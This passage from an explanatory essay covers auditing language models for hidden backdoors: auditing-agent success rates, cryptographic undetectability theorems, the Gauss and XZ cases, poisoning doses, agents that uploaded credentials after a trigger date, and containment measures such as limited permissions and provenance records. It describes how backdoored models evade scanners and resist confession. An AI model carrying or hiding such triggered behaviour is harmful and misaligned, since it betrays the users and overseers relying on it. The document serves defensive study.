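Without the helper model, the last three techniques were no better than plain chat. Tools that read or change activations did worse overall than the best prompting tools, but they helped with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit, because the agent used the tool too little, couldn't tell useful evidence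 from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess.

How the behaviour was trained into the model mattered at least as much as the tool. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of its attempts on models trained on documents. The advantage over plain chat largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, which is presumably the combination an attacker would choose.

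The 58% cannot go into the formula for a clean scan because the test gives no false-alarm rate. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and an investigator told to make ten guesses would also make ten about a clean model. Several of the behaviours were also active without a rare trigger. Flattery shows up in ordinary answers, and the agent recognised a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts using chat alone. Behaviours that wait for a rare trigger should be harder to find. But the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku 4.5, so a stronger investigator might do considerably better on the same test.

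### What the theorems rule out

Better scanners would miss fewer backdoors, but cryptographers have proved that some will escape any practical scanner. They count a scanner as practical if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change the last few digits of anyone's requested loan amount so that the model approves the loan. The paper has two main theorems about what the bank can find out:

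- If the bank can only supply inputs and read outputs, the company can hide a backdoor in any model whatever. Even with the original model for comparison, no practical test will find a single input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption on which much of internet security already rests.
- For certain simple kinds of model, the company can hide a backdoor even if the bank has the complete model, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with those random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, are too hard to solve in practice.

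The first theorem covers language models only when the auditor cannot inspect their internals. The second allows the auditor full access but applies only to models that process their inputs through a layer of randomly chosen features. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could hide a backdoor from an auditor with full access when using other popular training methods.

An auditor may have a better chance while the model is running, because the trigger must then appear in an input the auditor can see. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this case as a game. An attacker picks a function that answers yes or no. A trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker alters the function so that its answer to the trigger changes, while at most a fraction ε of all answers change. The defender receives either the original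 function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

If computing time is no object, the outcome depends on how flexible the functions are. The measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For large d, the defender's best chance of winning is about

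$$
1 - c\,d\,\varepsilon
$$

where c is a constant, and it never falls below one half, since the defender can always guess. With d at a million, a backdoor that changes one answer in a trillion is almost certain to be caught, while one that changes one answer in a million may leave the defender guessing. Rarity therefore helps this defender, although it defeats one who tests at random. The reason is that a function which departs from a normal one in so few places has to be a very odd function. The defender can construct a more ordinary function that agrees with it almost everywhere, and check whether the two agree on the suspicious input.

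The defender's general method takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with a practical amount of computing power can still win if the functions belong to a class that a program can learn efficiently from examples. But for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, they prove that no practical defender does noticeably better than guessing. This second result assumes that one-way functions exist, and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two identically behaving programs a scrambled version came from.

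The favourable theorems among these results assume that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues require this because an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to hide a backdoor. Someone who plants a secret phrase does choose the trigger, so the theorems do not protect against every such attacker.

### Gauss and XZ Utils

Attackers have used cryptography to conceal trigger conditions in ordinary software. In 2012 the security company Kaspersky found a spying program called Gauss, mostly on computers in Lebanon. Part of Gauss was encrypted, and the program did not contain the key. Instead, Gauss tried to build the key from the names of folders and installed programs on each computer it infected. It put each combination of names through a one-way function thousands of times and compared the result with a stored value. The encrypted part would unlock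 only on a computer with the right combination.

Kaspersky's researchers could read this check in full. They tried millions of combinations without success and then asked the public for help. They knew that Gauss contained a dormant conditional behaviour and roughly what kind of fact would trigger it, but not which computer it was meant for or what it would do there. An auditor who finds such a behaviour but can't decrypt it should report a backdoor with an unknown payload rather than call the program clean.

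The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 was better hidden. XZ Utils is a free compression package that many Linux systems include, and on some of them the remote login program loads part of it. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a trusted maintainer, and then put a backdoor into two releases. It let its maker run commands on an affected machine through the login service, provided they were signed with the maker's private key. To anyone else, the machine seemed to behave normally. A tester who sent login requests and checked the replies, like the bank in the first theorem, had no realistic chance of triggering the backdoor.

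Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the releases containing it. Freund was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. The signature protected the trigger but did not hide the work the backdoor did while installing itself in the login program. Once Freund knew where to look, he could examine the malicious code.

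An auditor of language models can't count on a delay to reveal a hidden rule. A rule stored in a network's weights need not slow the network down, since it normally does much the same arithmetic for each token whether or not the trigger is present.

### Which attackers the proofs describe

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that attackers build them or that a given attacker could. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training or the finished model and makes no mistakes. The XZ Utils backdoor used excellent cryptography but was discovered through a side effect. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would accidentally produce anything like their scrambled circuits, although they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to understand in a looser sense. They also say that a developer who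 has the whole training history may be able to find a trigger that is hidden in the finished model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more precise reply for attackers who can only poison training data. Suppose an attacker labels some examples as triggers and others as normal, and training on them teaches a model to recognise new triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and learn the attacker's rule too. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model that way either.

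Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and it counted as a trigger if

$$
(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ge 512
$$

where "mod 1024" means the remainder after dividing by 1,024, and the attacker keeps the multipliers w secret. In the easy version, one multiplier was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models told new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models came within three percentage points of them. In the hard version, all 16 multipliers were random. The attacker's models learned most of their training examples by heart, but on new inputs both sides did no better than a coin toss.

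A secret key does not by itself make a poisoned model's rule impossible to recover, but the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor facing an unknown backdoor has none. Kaneko tried to get them with an existing trigger-inversion tool, for triggers that require several strings at once. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than a defender given the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool was also given the payload in advance. Kaneko claims only to reconstruct a backdoor's rule, not to detect whether a model has a backdoor.

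An auditor should therefore weigh the impossibility results according to who might have planted the backdoor. A stranger who puts poisoned documents on the web usually has no control over the weights or the random numbers, and Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic hardness. In that case, a clean result from a scanner with a good record on poisoned models is useful evidence for the kinds of trigger it covers. A supplier who trains the model, however, can write a rule directly into the weights. Researchers have already built cryptographic backdoors into the kind of network that language models use, so that nobody without the key can trigger the behaviour.

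A buyer who distrusts the supplier may do better to check the training than the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove that it ran an agreed training program correctly, using random numbers that the buyer provides. That would block their second kind of backdoor, but the proof would take much more computing than the training. This approach also works only if the buyer knows which program to run, and many buyers hire a supplier because they don't know that.

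## Limiting the harm when a dormant behaviour cannot be ruled out

Audits of language models often end without a clear answer, and somebody then has to decide whether to use the model anyway. The expected harm from a dormant conditional behaviour is

$$
P(\text{present}) \times P(\text{trigger met} \mid \text{present}) \times (\text{harm if the payload runs})
$$

An audit mostly tells the owner about the first factor. The other two depend largely on how the owner sets the system up. That leaves four options, which the owner can combine:

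- Refuse the system. This makes sense if a similar one with a better-documented history is available, or if nobody could recover from the worst outcome. But the replacement has risks of its own.
- Disable the payload by removing something it needs. This works even if the trigger is unknown, but it also slows or stops any legitimate use of the same part.
- Restrict what the system can reach. The owner keeps most of the benefit, but a payload that needs only the access required for the job can still run.
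- Accept the risk and keep checking. This is reasonable if the damage would be small, easy to notice and reversible. It is a poor choice if one activation is enough to cause a disaster.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that training has removed a backdoor from a model's weights, so it is safer to disable something outside the model.

### Making missiles slow to launch

Nobody outside Russia could establish whether its missiles would revert to stored targets if launched by accident. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) proposed physical changes that would make the answer matter much less.

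The easiest was to pin open the switches that allow a silo-based missile's engines to ignite. While the pin is in place, nobody can fire the missile remotely, whatever its software does. A maintenance crew has to enter the silo, remove the pin and close the switch by hand. The United States had already done this to its Minuteman II missiles in 1991, and Blair and colleagues wanted it to pin about 500 Minuteman IIIs as well. They proposed other steps for other missiles:

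| Step | What it takes to undo | How the other country could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pin open the ignition switches | A crew visit to every silo | Random inspections |
| Put the warheads in storage | Weeks of work | Satellites, then inspections to confirm that the warheads are gone |
| Remove the device that opens a silo's lid | A large crane | Random inspections |
| Disable truck-mounted launchers | At least a few hours | Random inspections |
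| Keep submarines on low alert | At least 24 hours | Satellites can count submarines in port; those at sea would need elaborate new arrangements |

Russian experts objected that their country had nowhere to store so many warheads, which is why the list includes silo lids. Submarines were the hardest case. About half of the American submarines at sea already needed around 18 hours to get ready, and their crews could lengthen the delay by removing the missiles' guidance systems and storing them on board. Russian crews could not do the same because they can't reach their missiles from inside the submarine.

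Blair and colleagues also suggested electronic seals, readable by satellite, that would show whether anyone had put a removed part back. Such a seal would be better evidence than a tag that reports where a missile is aimed, because a missile might change its aim at launch but can't replace a missing part.

Unlike detargeting, these steps also protect against a launch that a president orders because of a false alarm. In 1995 the Russians needed about eight minutes to decide that the Norwegian rocket was harmless. If every missile took hours to prepare, an alarm like that would be resolved before leaders could launch anything.

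One objection is that both countries might hurry to restore their missiles in a crisis, each afraid that the other would finish first and attack. Blair and colleagues don't discuss such a race, but they do address the underlying fear of a secretly prepared attack. After all the proposed steps, the United States would still have up to 576 warheads on six submarines that Russia couldn't find. Russia would have between 128 and 400 on two submarines, and a few more on hidden trucks. Neither country could therefore expect to escape retaliation by finishing first. Blair and colleagues also wanted stronger verification, so that each country would know if another was preparing its missiles.

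This answer is stronger for the United States than for Russia, which would depend on just two submarines staying hidden. Verification could also make a race worse, since a satellite picture of crews removing pins might prompt the other country to start removing its own. The time needed to restore the whole force matters here. If 50 crews can each restore one silo every two hours, the first 50 missiles are ready after two hours, but all 500 take 20 hours. Steps that take weeks to undo leave more time to talk, and Blair and colleagues wanted the United States, if Russia reciprocated, to replace the pins with something much slower to reverse.

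Pinning a switch also leaves the missile's software unchanged. If a missile does revert to a stored target, it will do so again once a crew removes the pin. The crew would probably remove it during a crisis, when an accident would be most dangerous.

### Leaving a triggered agent nothing to act on

The software equivalent of a pinned switch is a limit that the program can't lift, such as a file permission that the operating system enforces. As Matsuoka notes, an agent without write authority can't delete protected data on its own. An instruction not to delete files is not such a limit, because a triggered model may ignore it.

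The poisoned agents that uploaded their users' credentials once the date reached 2026 needed to read the credentials and contact the attacker's server. An operator could block both by keeping the credentials in a separate service that logs in on the agent's behalf and by allowing network connections only to listed addresses. The upload would then fail even if the trigger worked every time. The network log would also record the failed attempt, which might be the first sign that the model has a backdoor.

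Pogorelec reports that Microsoft similarly advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in isolated environments, limiting outgoing connections, and requiring a person to approve commands with serious effects. That person should see the command itself rather than the agent's description of it, since those poisoned agents never mentioned the upload in their replies.

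These precautions are worth taking even if the model has no backdoor. In June 2026 a Mozilla security team showed that a harmless-looking code repository could lead a coding agent to download and run an attacker's program during routine set-up, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*. The same precautions would limit the damage from such an attack.

Restricting a model's permissions helps less when the dormant behaviour is to do its assigned job badly. A model that approves loans can approve the wrong ones, and a model that writes code can introduce security holes. The owner can instead check the output or delay its effect. For example, an agent that clears out old records could move them to a folder that a separate program empties after 30 days, which gives staff time to notice a mistake.

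A second model can check the first one's commands, but the two should be unrelated. If each independently has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both do is 0.01%. With two copies of the same model, the chance is still 1%.

Backups need the same separation. Matsuoka warns that if an agent's account can also change the backups, restoring the system may fail. The backups should belong to an account the agent can't use and preferably be kept in storage that blocks all changes for a fixed period. That period has to be longer than it takes to notice the damage. If a payload alters records and staff notice after 60 days, daily backups that go back only 30 days will all contain altered records. A backup can also contain the dormant instruction, for example in the agent's stored memory, so the owner should rebuild the agent from trusted files and restore only the business data from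 the backup.

Agents that exchange messages can pass a dormant instruction to one another. Matsuoka gives an example with invented numbers and two groups of agents. The instruction would not keep spreading within either group alone, but when the groups exchange messages, the expected number of carriers eventually grows by a factor of 1.092 per round, or about eightyfold over 50 rounds. Isolating the agents from outside messages and limiting what they store reduce the factor to 0.381, so the instruction dies out.

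### Provenance

Provenance is evidence of who made a system, what they made it from and who has changed it since. For ordinary software, the strongest kind is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. To allow this, programmers remove whatever varies between builds, such as the time of compilation. Several independent groups then build the program and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from their files. Changing even one character of a file gives a completely different hash.

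This check would have helped against the SolarWinds intruders, who swapped a source file while the company's machine was compiling. An outsider who compiled the genuine source would have got a file with a different hash. But a reproducible build shows only that the program matches its source. Davis Lu's lock-out code would have passed because it was in the source. A backdoor inserted by a compromised compiler would also have passed if all the groups used that compiler.

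Training a neural network is harder to repeat exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training splits its sums among many processors, which may finish in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow over millions of steps. Developers can force a fixed order, though this slows training somewhat, but an outsider who wants to check a large model would still have to pay to repeat the whole training run. Even an exact match would prove only that the model came from the stated data, which might contain poisoned examples.

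A cheaper alternative is for the developer to keep a signed record. The developer calculates a hash for each data file, training program and saved version of the model, lists which came from which, and signs the list with a private key. A buyer can then confirm that the model is the one the developer released. An auditor can use the record to identify the right base model for comparison and, if somebody later finds poisoned data, to trace which models need to be re-examined.

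A signature doesn't show that the model is safe. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that signatures, hashes and similar records improve transparency but do not establish safe behaviour by themselves. SolarWinds signed a compromised update because intruders had already changed the code.

A hash is also useless if nobody compares it with the file. In September 2026, security researchers disclosed that four major coding agents requested a specific, reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the disclosure.

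Screening the training data can help, but a filter has to catch nearly all of the poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that poisoning 0.1% of the initial training data planted a backdoor in an agent even though all later training was clean. In the largest model, the trigger set off the payload about 92% of the time. The attack still worked occasionally when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives these doses as 500,000 and 2,500 documents. A filter that caught 99% of the larger dose would miss 5,000 documents, twice the smaller dose.

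Attackers can also poison a model later, during post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw language model into an assistant or agent. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and model files from this stage can let an attacker run commands on the computer where a coding agent works. Syros and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, recommend checking a model's provenance, screening its behaviour, isolating it, giving it as few tools as possible and testing it in the software where it will run. They also found that a backdoored coding model can score higher than the original on standard benchmarks, so good scores are no reason to skip these checks.

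Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises comparing each version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after every update. The advice applies to a company's own models too, because an intruder who gets into its storage or development systems could edit the weights.

### When an audit result expires

An audit result applies only to the system and conditions tested. Syros and colleagues built backdoors that required both a trigger and the presence of a certain tool. With the tool available, the payload ran in 63% of triggered tests on one model and 95% on another. Without it, the payload never ran. An auditor who tested these models without the tool would have found nothing, even if they had used the trigger, and their result would no longer have applied once somebody added the tool.

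| Change | Why the old result no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, an added adapter or a merger with another model | The weights are different, and the new data may contain poison | Comparison with the previous version, trigger search, and the count of clean tests from zero |
| Compression, which stores the weights with fewer digits | Nearly every weight changes slightly, and whoever compresses the model can also alter it | The same checks, on the compressed file |
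| New tools or permissions | They can complete a trigger or give a payload something to act on | Staged tests with the new tools, and a review of the worst possible outcome |
| New memory, instructions or templates | They can contain a conditional rule of their own | A review of the stored text, and tests with it loaded |
| New users, languages, places or dates | The old tests don't represent the new use | Tests under the new conditions |

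The passage of time can also count as a change. The NuGet packages had trigger dates in 2027 and 2028, so an auditor who set the clock forward by only six months would have missed them. An audit report should state the latest date tested, and the next audit should take place before that date.

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, such as when an agent saves notes from its conversations to its memory every day. The formula for the standby generator gives a rough idea of how often to check that memory for harmful instructions. If they enter at a rate of 0.1 a year and every check finds and removes them, the average chance that the memory contains one is about 5% with yearly checks and 0.4% with monthly ones.

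A better detection method or new evidence about the supplier is also a reason to audit again. It doesn't invalidate the earlier result, but it may change how far that result can be trusted.

### A company adopting a downloaded model

Suppose a firm wants to use a model that a stranger fine-tuned to read invoices and prepare payments. The firm first looks for an equivalent from a supplier it knows but finds none that works well enough.

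The firm records the hashes of the model, its template and its add-ons, then scans the files for malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls malware scanning a first line of defence but treats a backdoor in the weights as a separate, subtler problem. The firm therefore gets the base model from its original publisher, compares the weights, runs the same ordinary tasks through both models, and uses a trigger scanner. It also tests the model with simulated dates up to the end of 2028. None of these checks finds a problem. If 1% of such models have a backdoor and the scanner can't find half of all backdoors because of their type, the chance that this model has one might still be about 0.56%.

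Anyone who sends the firm an invoice can put text in front of the model, so the firm assumes that an attacker could supply the trigger. If the model had full access to a bank account holding €3 million, the expected loss would be 0.56% of that, or €16,800. A firm that couldn't survive losing the €3 million should not rely on this average.

The firm therefore lets the model read invoices and draft payments, but gives it no internet connection and no ability to send money. A separate program rejects any draft whose account number doesn't match the firm's list of suppliers and caps total payments at €20,000 a day. A person approves every change to the list. If a triggered model overpaid existing suppliers and staff took five days to notice, the firm could lose at most €100,000. This limit lowers the expected loss to €560.

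The firm then sets a schedule:

| When | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Every time the model starts | Compares the hashes of all its files with the record |
| Every day | Checks payments against orders, and looks at rejected drafts and blocked connections |
| Every month | Reviews the model's memory and restores a backup on an isolated machine |
| Before any change in the table of voided results | Repeats the checks listed there |
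| Every year, and before the end of 2028 at the latest | Repeats the full audit with later dates and the newest scanners |

Four months later, the firm wants to compress the model to run it on a cheaper machine, and to let it email suppliers about missing invoices. The firm does the compression itself, using the same settings for the base model, and repeats the comparison and the trigger search on the compressed files. The email tool could complete a trigger and would also give a payload a way to send the firm's data out, so the firm repeats its staged tests with the tool present. It also sets the mail server to accept only a fixed message, with blanks for the invoice number and date, and only to addresses on the supplier list. Before switching the tool on, staff try sending a different message and a message to an unlisted address, and confirm that the server blocks both.
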